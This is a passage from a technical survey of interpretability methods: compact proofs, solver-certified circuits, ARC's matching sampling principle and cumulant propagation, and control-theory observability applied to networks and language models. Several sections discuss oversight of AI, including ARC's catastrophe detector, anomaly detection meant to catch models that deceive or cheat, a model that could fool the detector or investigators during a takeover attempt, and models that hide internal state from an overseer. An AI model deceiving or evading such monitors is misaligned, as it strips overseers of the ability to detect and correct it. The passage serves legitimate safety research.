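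A guarantee of 0% is weaker evidence against an explanation. The earlier explanation makes correct observations about individual neurons, and Wu and colleagues concede that their verifier may have been needlessly pessimistic. Turning an informal explanation into a program takes judgement, and another team might do it better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because they reward many of the qualities of a good explanation (Jaburi also worked on the rearrangement study). But a tight guarantee doesn't show which algorithm a network uses. For example, describing the small adder from the previous section as adding in one step or in two would give about equally short proofs that it is always right.

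### From toy tasks to a language model

In each of these studies, researchers designed the proof by hand for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a general method for constructing proofs. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it describes the activations of many layers with a single list of features. The method tracks these features from layer to layer and adds up the errors, so in principle anyone who can train a crosscoder on a model can produce a proof about that model.

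The recipe works best if each neuron responds to one feature at a time. Suppose one feature contributes 3 to a neuron's input and another contributes −2. The neuron outputs ReLU(1) = 1, but adding up its response to each feature separately gives 3 + 0 = 3. The paper tested how common such interactions are in TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. On average, the largest contribution to a neuron made up only 30% of the total size of all contributions. Penalizing the other contributions while training the crosscoder raised this to 60%, and the crosscoder reconstructed the activations almost as accurately.

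With such a penalty, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron of a middle layer preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. This was still far from enough for a proof about the whole model, because each layer can magnify errors from the one before. The paper obtained non-vacuous bounds only within individual layers of neurons. The intended theorem would also cover only the model's average loss on its training data, not its performance on new text.

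### Circuits that a solver can certify

Other researchers have given up on guarantees for a whole task and used automated solvers to certify circuits over small regions of input. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a circuit $C$ input-robust if

$$\| f_C(z) - f(z) \| \le \delta \quad \text{for every input } z \text{ in the region}$$

where $f$ is the full network, $f_C$ is the network with everything outside the circuit fixed at constant values, and $\delta$ is the permitted difference. A region consists of all the images within a small distance of some chosen ones. It contains infinitely many images, so no amount of sampling can establish the condition.

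Hadad and colleagues check it by joining the network to a copy of the circuit, feeding both the same input, and using a solver to determine whether their outputs can differ by more than $\delta$. The solver, α,β-CROWN, bounds the outputs across the whole region instead of trying individual images. To find a circuit, they start with the entire network and try removing one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the solver certifies what is left.

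They compared this method with one that makes the same removals but tests them on sampled images. The networks were standard test cases from solver competitions. Circuit sizes below are in neurons for the handwritten digits and in convolutional filters (small pattern detectors) for the others.

| Images | Average size, sampled | Average size, certified | Time, sampled | Time, certified | Sampled circuits that hold across the region |
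|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 0.31 s | 612 s | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 0.23 s | 2,971 s | 46.5% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 0.11 s | 991 s | 27.6% |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 0.01 s | 180 s | 9.5% |

Every certified circuit holds across its region by construction. The certified circuits are only slightly larger than the sampled ones, so most sampled circuits lacked a few components that mattered under small changes to the images.

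A circuit might also match the network only for the constant values that researchers assign to the components outside it, usually zero or each component's average. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a patching-robust circuit, which must keep matching the network for any values the other components could take on inputs in the region. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages met this condition, depending on the images and the method. Certifying this condition took about 90 minutes per circuit for the CIFAR-10 network.

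A certified circuit may not be unique. In a toy example from the paper, six components feed an XOR whose output always equals the input $x_2$. One component computes $x_2$ and is a perfect circuit by itself. Another computes $x_1$ and a third computes $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and these two together are also a perfect circuit, from which neither can be removed. A certificate shows that the circuit and the network agree, within $\delta$, on images close to the chosen ones, but not that the network is right.

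### Building a model to fit the proof

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) applied solvers to language models. In a transformer with about 8,000 parameters, Somani certified circuits that choose the closing quotation mark or bracket to match an opening one. Each task had only 128 possible inputs, so checking every input could establish that the circuits were correct. The solver also proved that small changes to the final activations would not alter the choice.

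Certifying circuits found in the existing model didn't work at the size of GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters, so Somani changed the model. The new version uses a form of attention and an activation function that suit solvers, and it has no normalisation steps. Short symbolic programs replace the attention heads in the circuit. After similar replacements in the smaller model, further training had restored the right behaviour through other parts of the network and left the program unused. To prevent this in the larger model, Somani froze every weight except those that carry the program's output.

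The resulting circuit for quotation marks has just three connections. In 67 seconds, the solver confirmed that the circuit chooses the right mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list, that irrelevant details don't affect its choice, that each connection is needed for some prompt, and that shifting every final activation by up to 0.01 never changes the choice. For brackets, which need essentially the same algorithm with different symbols, Somani could extract an exact circuit only by keeping all 144 attention heads. Somani states that the quotation-mark result verifies a constructed model on the listed prompts, not the original model.

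### What the guarantees cover

Compact proofs specify their reader more precisely than the other definitions of legibility so far. The reader is a verifier, and its effort is the number of operations it performs. This leaves out the human effort of finding the explanation and designing the verifier, which took a research team for each toy task. A network can fail to meet this definition, as about half of the rearrangement networks did, though the problem may be the verifier rather than the network. The approach's greatest strength is that anyone can check a result by rerunning the verifier.

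The guarantees extend to unseen inputs, but they are loose. A guarantee of 95.3% on the max-of-four task allows up to about 790,000 wrong answers. By the $3/n$ rule, 64 random tests with no errors would support the same limit on the error rate with 95% confidence, using a tiny fraction of the computation. However, the proof's verifier also establishes which inputs are safe. The model can't fail on those inputs, even if an adversary chooses among them, and no random sample can show that.

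*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that compact proofs and certified circuits are still limited to small models because the techniques are hard to scale. The accuracy guarantees for whole transformers come from the max-of-K models, which have at most about 13,000 parameters. TinyStories-Instruct-33M is much larger, but its non-vacuous bounds apply to one layer at a time. Somani's model, which is roughly the size of GPT-2 small, appears to be the largest with any guarantee of this kind, and that guarantee covers the choice between two quotation marks on 1,280 prompts.

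## Can an algorithm understand a network that no person can read?

ARC gives up the guarantees of compact proofs and looks for accurate estimates instead. Its standard example is a detector that flags a model's output as catastrophic only when three conditions all hold. Suppose each condition holds for one input in a million, and the three are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then

$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}$$

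ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) compares two ways of reaching this number. Running the model on random inputs until a catastrophe occurs would take about $10^{18}$ samples. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each one separately, with about 3 million samples in total.

This shortcut works only if the three conditions are independent. If one unusual phrase in the input made all three hold, catastrophes would occur once in a million inputs, a trillion times more often than estimated. The estimate is therefore only as reliable as the knowledge of the network's structure it is based on.

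### An explanation written for an algorithm

ARC imagines an explanation of the network in a formal language, perhaps as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm, rather than a person, would use the explanation and the weights to estimate the network's average behaviour. Developers could then train a model to lower its estimated rate of catastrophe, while a second process searched for the kinds of input that raise it.

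ARC used to call these heuristic explanations, because they can rely on plausible assumptions that nobody has proved. Mathematicians reason this way about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. Near one million, about one number in 14 is prime. If $n$ and $n+2$ were prime independently, about one number in 190 would start a pair. The actual rate is closer to one in 145, because they are not quite independent (if $n$ is odd, so is $n+2$). A better heuristic argument takes this into account and gets the right rate, though nobody has proved that there are infinitely many pairs.

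### The matching sampling principle

ARC judges whether an estimate is good enough by comparing it with random sampling. If we run a network on $N$ random inputs and average the outputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by $N$. If we set $N = 1/\varepsilon^2$, a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ corresponds to 10,000 runs.

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that an algorithm can do at least as well by reasoning from the network's structure. In its first version, every architecture $M$ has an estimator $G$, and every setting of the weights $\theta$ has an explanation $\pi$ whose length is at most proportional to that of $\theta$. For every tolerance $\varepsilon$, the estimator must meet three requirements:

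- It takes no longer than about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network.
- Its squared error is at most $\varepsilon^2$ times the variance of the network's output.
- It is "mechanistic", which roughly means that it deduces its estimate instead of generalising from examples.

This version has a loophole. The explanation can simply state the average output, and the estimator can repeat it.

To close the loophole, ARC gives the network a second input, $c$, called the context. We could think of $c$ as the opening of a prompt and $x$ as the rest. The estimator now has to find the average over $x$ for a context chosen at random:

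$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big]$$

The left side is the estimator's squared error, averaged over contexts, and the right side is the error sampling would have. If the context is 100 bits long, there are about $10^{30}$ possible contexts, each with its own average. An explanation no larger than the network can't list all these averages, so it has to contain something more general.

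The principle requires the estimator only to match sampling, because some behaviour has no structure to exploit. Suppose a network's output depends on just 10 bits of its input, and each of the 1,024 combinations gives 0 or 1 as if by coin flip. An estimator with time for 512 runs can check half the combinations and count the rest as 50/50. Its expected squared error is about a quarter of what 512 random samples would give, a modest improvement. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have far more structure.

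An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, so ARC has a "train and explain" version, in which a second algorithm runs alongside training and builds the explanation as the network learns. This second algorithm may take about as long as training, which could double the cost of producing a model. ARC considers that extra cost small if it avoids a catastrophe.

A false explanation can mislead the estimator, though not the verifier in a compact proof. ARC accepts this risk because the "train and explain" version already requires accuracy on average over training runs. ARC also argues that some true explanations can't be checked. If training tried many random networks and kept one with an unusual average, nothing in the final weights would explain that average, and the explanation could only be that the network had it by chance. To make explanations checkable, ARC would have to multiply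 the estimator's allowed time by roughly the network's size.

### What counts as mechanistic?

Random sampling already meets the requirements on time and error, so the principle would be trivially true if it didn't also require the estimator to be mechanistic. But ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic."

In an example from ARC, an explanation gives no reason to expect a network's average output to differ from 0, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that the estimator runs. A sampling algorithm would conclude that the average is 1, while a mechanistic estimator adds up only the outputs it has checked. There are about a million possible 20-bit inputs, so for a network that takes them, the mechanistic estimate is 100 divided by a million, or about 0.0001. ARC believes that if the network does output 1 on every input, a short explanation of this exists, but the estimator can't return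 1 without that explanation.

Michael Winer's 2026 post on ARC's blog, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, gives a working rule that the estimator must never assume unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule also covers parts of the network, so if two neurons fire together on 100 samples, the estimator may not assume that they do so in general. It may use random numbers to choose which cases to examine, as long as it doesn't treat those cases as representative.

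For some activation functions, ARC's algorithms calculate an average by evaluating the function at 100 chosen points, which the researchers concede is arguably not mechanistic. Even if ARC's views on what counts as mechanistic are firm enough to guide its research, as it says, outsiders can't prove or refute a conjecture whose central term is undefined. Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that the principle could eventually provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, but for now the principle depends on having one.

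### From one layer to the next

ARC's most successful mechanistic method so far is cumulant propagation. It starts with a statistical description of the inputs and computes how each layer changes that description, without running any individual input through the network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are plain layered networks. The version that tracks means and covariances is simple enough to follow by hand.

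Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent inputs that each follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. Two neurons compute

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2)$$

Before the ReLU, both sums have mean 0 and variance 1 (for the second, $0.36 + 0.64$), and their covariance is 0.6. The ReLU replaces the negative half of each bell curve with zero. Calculus then gives each neuron's exact mean and variance:

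$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.399, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2\pi} \approx 0.341$$

The algorithm approximates the covariance. A ReLU passes on changes in its input only when that input is positive, which here is half the time. The algorithm therefore multiplies the covariance by 0.5 once for each of the two neurons, which gives 0.15, while the true value is 0.18.

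Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2)$. The difference $h_1 - h_2$ has mean 0 and an estimated variance of $0.341 + 0.341 - 2 \times 0.15 = 0.382$. The algorithm treats this difference as another Gaussian and estimates the neuron's average output as $\sqrt{0.382} \times 0.399 \approx 0.247$. The true average is 0.178, and averaging about 28 random samples would typically give an equally close estimate.

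The estimate is poor because the network is narrow. About 35% of the time, both neurons are off and the difference is exactly zero, so its distribution is far from Gaussian. In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of small contributions, and by the central limit theorem such sums are close to Gaussian. The covariance between two different neurons also tends to be small, around $1/\sqrt{n}$ in a network with $n$ neurons per layer. At a width of 256 this is about 0.06, and the covariance shortcut is off by only about 2%.

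To correct what error remains, the algorithm can track more statistics. Means and covariances are the first- and second-order cumulants of a distribution. The third and higher orders measure how far it departs from a Gaussian, for instance by being lopsided. They quickly become expensive. A full table of third-order cumulants for 256 neurons has about 17 million entries, and a fourth-order table has over 4 billion. (A compressed way of storing these tables, which Wu and colleagues call factorized, saves a factor of about $n$ in running time.)

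### Beating sampling on random networks

Wu and colleagues tested the method on ReLU networks with random weights. Their algorithms read the weights of a particular network and estimate its average output over Gaussian inputs. The researchers ran about 17 billion samples to find the true averages.

On networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, the paper's best algorithms outperformed sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. The version that needs the least compute tracks means and one overall variance, and takes about as many operations as running such a network twice. Tracking all the covariances takes about as many operations as 700 runs. The versions that use the most compute track third- and fourth-order cumulants.

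The advantage shrinks with depth. The factorized algorithms beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers, but only by 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error grows at most in proportion to $(L/n)^K$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers and $K$ is the highest order tracked. Doubling the depth could therefore multiply the error by eight with third-order cumulants, whereas the error of sampling doesn't grow with depth.

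They also proved that, for any fixed depth, the factorized algorithm is faster than sampling once the network is wide enough. For small enough tolerances, it takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, but the experiments suggest that ReLU networks behave similarly. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. Measured by running time, the algorithms still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers, but they generally did less well than by operation count because parts of the code were inefficient.

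ARC has since started a contest to improve on these algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes. The first phase used networks of width 256 and depth 32, where the conjecture predicts trouble. A participant's survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, lists methods based on moments and cumulants as "closed as a competitor". That assessment may change, since by September 2026 at least one later entry was again building on third-order cumulant propagation.

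Rare events matter more for safety than averages. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output became the probability of a rare event. They gave their third-order algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 samples would need. For events much rarer than one in 5,695, an estimate from that many samples is less accurate on average than always guessing zero, because a batch that happens to contain such an event makes the estimate far too high.

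The algorithm's typical error was under 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000. It was more accurate than the alternatives down to a probability of about one in 57 million. For rarer events, no method did much better than guessing zero.

These are impressive results for a restricted problem. The rare event was an unusually large sum in a network with no learned structure, so its probability followed from the general shape of a distribution. But a few low-order statistics could completely miss a secret password that makes a trained model fail. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method has good guarantees only for networks at the start of training. They also used it to train a small network to imitate another, which worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

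### A trained network with ten weights

ARC's AlgZoo test cases show how much harder it is to understand trained networks. In the family ARC has studied longest, a network reads a list of numbers one at a time and reports the position of the second largest. The smallest network in this family reads only two numbers, so its task is to report the position of the smaller one. It has two neurons and ten weights, and makes a mistake on about one in 13,000 inputs.

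ARC worked out how this network operates and then built a perfect version by hand. After reading the first number, $x_0$, the perfect version computes

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_0), \qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_0)$$

After reading the second number, $x_1$, it updates both neurons:

$$a' = \mathrm{ReLU}(-a + b + x_1), \qquad b' = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - x_1)$$

Since $a - b$ always equals $x_0$, the new values are $a' = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_0)$ and $b' = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_0 - x_1)$. If $a'$ is larger, the first number was smaller, and if $b'$ is larger, the second was. For the inputs 3 and 1, the neurons end at 0 and 2, so the network correctly gives the second position.

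The trained network's weights are less tidy. Its decision depends on the sign of $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, where the two coefficients vary by input region. In most regions, their relative sizes guarantee the right answer. In the remaining two, the coefficients are equal only to within about one part in 2,048, so the network can go wrong when its inputs are almost tied. By simple geometry, this mismatch gives an error rate of one in $2\pi \times 2{,}048$, or about one in 13,000. Calculating the rate this way takes a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

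ARC also measures how complete an explanation is, using a method it calls surprise accounting. The method adds up bits of surprise from each check that could easily have turned out differently and from anything about the network's accuracy that remains unexplained. In this case, checking the signs and sizes of weights adds 14 bits, and comparing coefficients in the safe regions adds 4. Finding two pairs of coefficients that match to one part in 2,048 adds 11 bits per pair, for a total of 40. ARC considers an explanation complete if its total surprise is no greater than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. It judges that 40 bits plausibly meets this standard.

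Checking region by region fails for larger networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. For the network with 32 weights, which takes three numbers, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. The next network ARC studied closely has 16 neurons and 432 weights, takes ten numbers, and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of its neurons do. One, for example, holds the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. Most of the other 11 have too many connections to separate in this way. ARC has no estimate of the network's accuracy that competes with sampling, and has set finding one as an open challenge.

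Several people have taken up the challenge. One found that a simple formula closely predicts four of the neurons from the two largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. Another described the network's state as moving along a spiral whose angle encodes a position in the list. These accounts relied partly on patterns observed in samples, so ARC asked for an accuracy estimate deduced from the weights.

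A developer has since claimed an exact solution whose calculated accuracy matches a sampled one to six decimal places. The claim is hard to assess because the code was private. The match is also suspiciously close, since an independent random sample would need roughly 100 billion runs to agree that well. The calculation may therefore have sorted the errors in the sample instead of predicting them from the weights.

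### The no-coincidence principle

ARC's programme assumes that there is structure to find in a trained network. The no-coincidence principle, a term from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, holds that if a simple heuristic argument makes an outcome look wildly improbable and it happens anyway, there is a structural reason. Suppose a reversible circuit assembled from random parts returns every 5-bit input unchanged. A reversible circuit on 5 bits can rearrange the 32 inputs in about $2.6 \times 10^{35}$ ways, so luck is not a credible explanation. The structural reason might be that the second half of the circuit undoes the first. Similarly, if a trained network's average output is far from what cumulant propagation predicts for random weights, training must have put some structure there.

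The principle generalises from experience in mathematics and physics, where researchers have eventually explained most surprising patterns. It allows heuristic arguments to be wrong, as long as a better argument exists. This makes it hard to refute, because an unexplained pattern may have an explanation that nobody has found yet. The principle also sets no limit on how long the explanation is or how hard it is to find.

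Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and returned as its executive director in 2026, thinks it very likely that networks have good explanations, but gives less than even odds that finding one is not much harder than training the network. He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. He also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

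### What ARC cannot yet do

According to Winer's post, ARC has no general way to describe the structure in a trained network or to use such a description. ARC's best guess is that structure is a form of compression. For instance, the game-playing system AlphaZero learned entirely by playing against itself, so the rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed determine all of its weights. But this short description is useless to an estimator that has no time to repeat the training. A useful explanation might therefore be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

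ARC hopes that watching training will make the structure easier to find. (If someone deliberately scrambled the finished weights, finding it afterwards might be impossible.)

Real data is another gap, because Wu and colleagues assumed Gaussian inputs and nobody has a formula for what people type into a chatbot. We can't deduce how often users ask for homework help, so ARC would allow sampling of inputs. For example, if we know that an input follows a bell curve but not where its centre is, we can estimate the centre from samples, then deduce the network's average output for that curve. Winer justifies this exception by arguing that, unlike nature, the model may have been trained in a way that shaped it to fool us. ARC has spent very little time on concrete versions of this problem.

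The least developed part is mechanistic anomaly detection, which aims to spot when a model's output looks good for the wrong reason. A security camera normally shows a diamond because the diamond is there. If a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens, the camera shows the same picture for a different reason. A method that could tell the two cases apart might catch models that deceive people or cheat on their tasks. According to Winer, nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined conjecture, and ARC has mostly set it aside.

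### Objections to the agenda

Critics of the agenda ask what use an explanation is if nobody can read it. Christiano answers that people would query the estimator. It would never output the claim that a chess program is not trying to win, but its estimate of the program's chance of winning should drop in games where the program isn't trying. Similarly, people could ask how likely it is that investigating an incident would reveal something badly wrong. The estimated probability should rise sharply if the model is attempting a takeover, unless the model could also deceive the investigators.

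ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the catastrophe detector could learn to fool it, and an accurate estimate of how often the detector fires doesn't help if the detector is wrong. Anomaly detection was meant to deal with this problem, so the lack of progress on it is serious.

A related objection is that alignment depends on what people want and on the situation, and that these facts are not in the weights. Christiano largely concedes the point for now. ARC's current work covers only quantities with precise definitions, and he says his ideas for extending it are far from a complete story. ARC directs readers to a series of posts by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, on obstacles to the agenda. Winer notes that much of what ARC now considers central came after those posts.

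### Checking an estimate nobody can sample

As a definition of legibility, the matching sampling principle specifies the reader unusually clearly, as an algorithm with a fixed time limit. But if the principle is true, every network has an adequate explanation, so being explainable in principle doesn't distinguish legible networks from illegible ones. A stricter standard would require that an existing algorithm can find and use the explanation, which currently excludes nearly every trained network.

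An estimator is straightforward to check on common events. A single estimate could be right by luck, so ARC suggests adding noise to a network's weights to produce many variants, and comparing the estimator's average error across them with that of sampling. But the events that motivate the programme are too rare to check this way. Nobody can draw $10^{18}$ samples to confirm a probability of $10^{-18}$, and the estimator doesn't come with a proof. People would have to trust it on rare events because it had worked on common ones, assuming that the two are similar.

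## How are reading a system's state and steering it connected?

The definitions so far are about reading a network, while control theory covers both reading and steering. For simple systems, it has an exact test for each, and a system can pass either test while failing the other.

### A cart on a track

Kalman (1960), in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, defined a system's state as the smallest set of numbers that someone needs to know now to predict its future behaviour. In a linear system, the state changes at each time step according to fixed weighted sums:

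$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B\,u(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,x(t)$$

Here $x$ is the state, $u$ is the input an operator chooses, and $y$ is the sensor output. The matrix $A$ determines how the state evolves by itself, $B$ determines how inputs affect it, and $C$ determines which parts of it the sensors measure.

Kalman introduced two properties of such systems. A system is controllable if inputs can drive it from any state to any other in a finite time. It is observable if someone who knows the matrices and the inputs can work out the state from the outputs over a finite time. For a state made of $n$ numbers, nLab's *controllability and observability* gives the standard tests, which use two matrices:

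$$\mathcal{C} = \begin{bmatrix} B & AB & \cdots & A^{n-1}B \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \mathcal{O} = \begin{bmatrix} C \\ CA \\ \vdots \\ CA^{n-1} \end{bmatrix}$$

The columns of $\mathcal{C}$ are the directions in which the latest and earlier inputs can push the state. The rows of $\mathcal{O}$ are the combinations of the starting state's components that successive readings measure. The system is controllable exactly when $\mathcal{C}$ has rank $n$, meaning that $n$ of its columns are independent, and observable exactly when $\mathcal{O}$ has rank $n$.

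Take a cart on a track, whose state is its position and velocity. At each step, its velocity adds to its position and stays the same unless someone pushes the cart. A push changes the velocity:

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \mathcal{C} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The controllability matrix has rank 2, so the operator can reach any position and velocity in two steps. For example, a push of 1 followed by a push of −1 moves the cart from rest at position 0 to rest at position 1.

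If the sensor shows the position, $C = (1, 0)$ and the rows of $\mathcal{O}$ are (1, 0) and (1, 1), so its rank is 2. From readings of 3 and then 5, the operator can work out that the velocity was 2. If the sensor is a speedometer, $C = (0, 1)$ and both rows are (0, 1), so the rank is 1. The operator can still drive the cart between any two states, but can't work out where it started from any number of readings.

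Now suppose the operator can slide the cart along the track but can't change its velocity, so $B = (1, 0)$. Both columns of $\mathcal{C}$ are then $(1, 0)$, and the rank is 1. With a position sensor, the operator can work out the velocity exactly but can't change it.

| Input changes | Sensor shows | Controllable? | Observable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity | Position | Yes | Yes |
| Velocity | Velocity | Yes | No |
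| Position | Position | No | Yes |
| Position | Velocity | No | No |

All four combinations occur, so neither property implies the other.

### What duality does and doesn't mean

The two tests have the same form because observability is controllability with the matrices transposed. Every linear system has a dual, which replaces $A$ with $A^\top$, takes inputs through $C^\top$ and reads outputs through $B^\top$. Transposing a matrix leaves its rank unchanged, so a system is controllable exactly when its dual is observable, and observable exactly when its dual is controllable.

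The dual of the cart with a speedometer has the matrix $A^\top$ and the input direction (0, 1). If we list its two variables in the opposite order, it becomes the cart in the third row of the table, which the operator can slide but not speed up.

Duality therefore relates two different systems. It lets mathematicians turn a theorem about steering into one about reading, but it doesn't make a steerable system readable.

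When a linear system has both properties, engineers can independently design one component that estimates the state and another that chooses inputs, then connect the two. nLab calls this the separation principle.

Gilbert (1963) pointed out that an unobservable system can behave in ways that nobody can detect from its outputs. Kalman gives an example in which two identical components receive the same input and the output is the sum of their states. Starting from rest, a single component with the right weights responds to every input just as the pair does, so engineers would normally treat the pair as one component. But if the input affects both components equally, it can't change the difference between their states, and the output never shows that difference.

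### Degrees of ease

The rank test shows only whether the state can be recovered from the readings, not how accurately. Suppose the speedometer also picks up a thousandth of the cart's position, so that $C = (0.001, 1)$. The observability matrix then has rank 2, but moving the cart by one unit changes each reading by only 0.001, a change that slight noise would hide.

Gramians are matrices that measure how easy a state is to reach or to see. Over $t$ steps, they are

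$$W_c = \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} A^k B B^\top (A^\top)^k, \qquad W_o = \sum_{k=0}^{t-1} (A^\top)^k C^\top C A^k$$

Stanford's *Controllability and state transfer* (2003), a set of lecture slides, shows that the least effort needed to take a system from zero to a state $x$ is $x^\top W_c^{-1} x$, where effort is the sum of the squared inputs. To move the cart one unit and stop it, the least effort is 2 over two steps and about 0.012 over ten.

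Similarly, $x^\top W_o\, x$ is the sum of the squared outputs that a system produces when it starts in state $x$ and receives no input. With a position sensor and ten readings, this sum is 10 for a cart at rest at position 1 and 285 for a cart that starts at position 0 with a velocity of 1. With a speedometer instead, the sum for the resting cart is 0.

*Neuroscience out of control* (Kao and Hennequin, 2019) applies these ideas to brains. In some experiments, monkeys move a cursor through the activity of recorded neurons. The monkeys struggle to learn controls that require activity patterns the circuit doesn't normally produce. Kao and Hennequin suggest that these patterns are directions with low controllability, which the monkeys could reach only with very strong inputs.

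Each Gramian by itself depends on the choice of units. If we measure the cart's position in millimetres instead of metres, its entry in $W_c$ grows by a factor of a million and its entry in $W_o$ shrinks by the same factor. Hankel singular values avoid this by combining the two:

$$\sigma_i = \sqrt{\lambda_i(W_c W_o)}$$

where $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the product. Suppose a system has two independent parts. One has a controllability of 100 but an observability of 0.0001, and the other scores 1 on both. Their Hankel singular values are 0.1 and 1, so the first part matters less to the relation between inputs and outputs, even though it is much easier to move.

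Engineers simplify stable systems with balanced truncation, which removes the parts with small values. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (2025) applies it to networks whose layers contain linear systems. *GHOST* (2026) estimates similar quantities from data for Mamba2, a language-model design of this kind that strict linear theory no longer fits. Its estimates combine how much each part of the hidden state varies with how strongly it affects the output. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) scores each token by its influence on all later outputs. These methods show which parts of a model matter, but not what those parts represent.

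### Treating a network as linear near one input

Small changes to a network's input usually have nearly linear effects, even though most networks aren't linear. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (Moon, 2025) uses this approximation to calculate Gramians for ordinary networks. The state is the list of all hidden activations. $B$ contains the derivative of each activation with respect to the input, and $C$ contains the derivative of the output with respect to each activation. The network has no memory from one step to the next, so $A = 0$ and the Gramians reduce to $W_c = BB^\top$ and $W_o = C^\top C$.

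Moon tested the method on two networks small enough to work through by hand. The first has one input, two hidden layers of two neurons each, and one output. At an input of 0.5, its single non-zero Hankel value is 0.288. The second has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and two outputs. At the input (0.3, −0.2), its two Hankel values are 0.198 and 0.003, so nearly all of the local effect passes through one direction in the activations. At (−2, −2), where the activation function flattens many neurons' responses, the larger value falls to 0.060 and different neurons become dominant.

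When $A = 0$, the Hankel values equal the singular values of $CB$, which is the slope of the output with respect to the input. They are therefore the same for any two networks that compute the same function, however much the networks differ inside. Networks that compute different functions can also have the same Hankel values. The slopes with respect to the two inputs are always equal in the first XOR network from the start of this reference, either (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and always opposite in the second. Both networks have a Hankel value of $\sqrt{2}$ wherever these slopes exist for inputs between 0 and 1.

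The scores for individual neurons do reflect the network's internals, but Moon's definition distorts them. Only the last hidden layer feeds directly into the output, so every earlier neuron gets an observability of zero, even though changing one affects the output through later layers. In the network with a single input, the importance scores also rank neurons only by how strongly that input affects them.

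A local analysis can also make a necessary neuron look useless. In the first XOR network, the second neuron is off at (0.2, 0.1), and small changes to the input don't turn it on, so its controllability there is zero. Moon suggests that directions with very small Hankel values are candidates for pruning, but without this neuron the network would get (1, 1) wrong. Repeating the analysis at many inputs would help, but it could still miss rare cases.

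Moon describes the method as local and static, presents it as a control engineer's change of viewpoint rather than a finished theory, and leaves language models to future work.

### Recovering a language model's state from its text

An overseer who sees only a model's text is in the position of an operator with a single sensor. Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, asked whether that sensor is enough. (The title comes from a partly joking question. They define "feelings" as internal experiences that an observer can't detect from outside, adapting a dictionary of psychology, and they make no claim that models are sentient.)

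They treat the model's context window, the stretch of recent tokens it can use, as its state. Each new token enters the window and pushes out the oldest. They first prove that after $t$ steps, an observer can reconstruct the last $t$ tokens of the state from the output. Once $t$ reaches the length of the window, the observer can reconstruct the whole state, because it then consists entirely of text the model has produced. An observer who also sees the original prompt knows the state from the beginning.

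The result relies on the model feeding its own tokens back to itself. A second theorem shows that if a model feeds back arbitrary vectors instead, it can be built to give the same output from every starting state, so its output reveals nothing about that state. The theorem proves only that some models with vector feedback hide their state.

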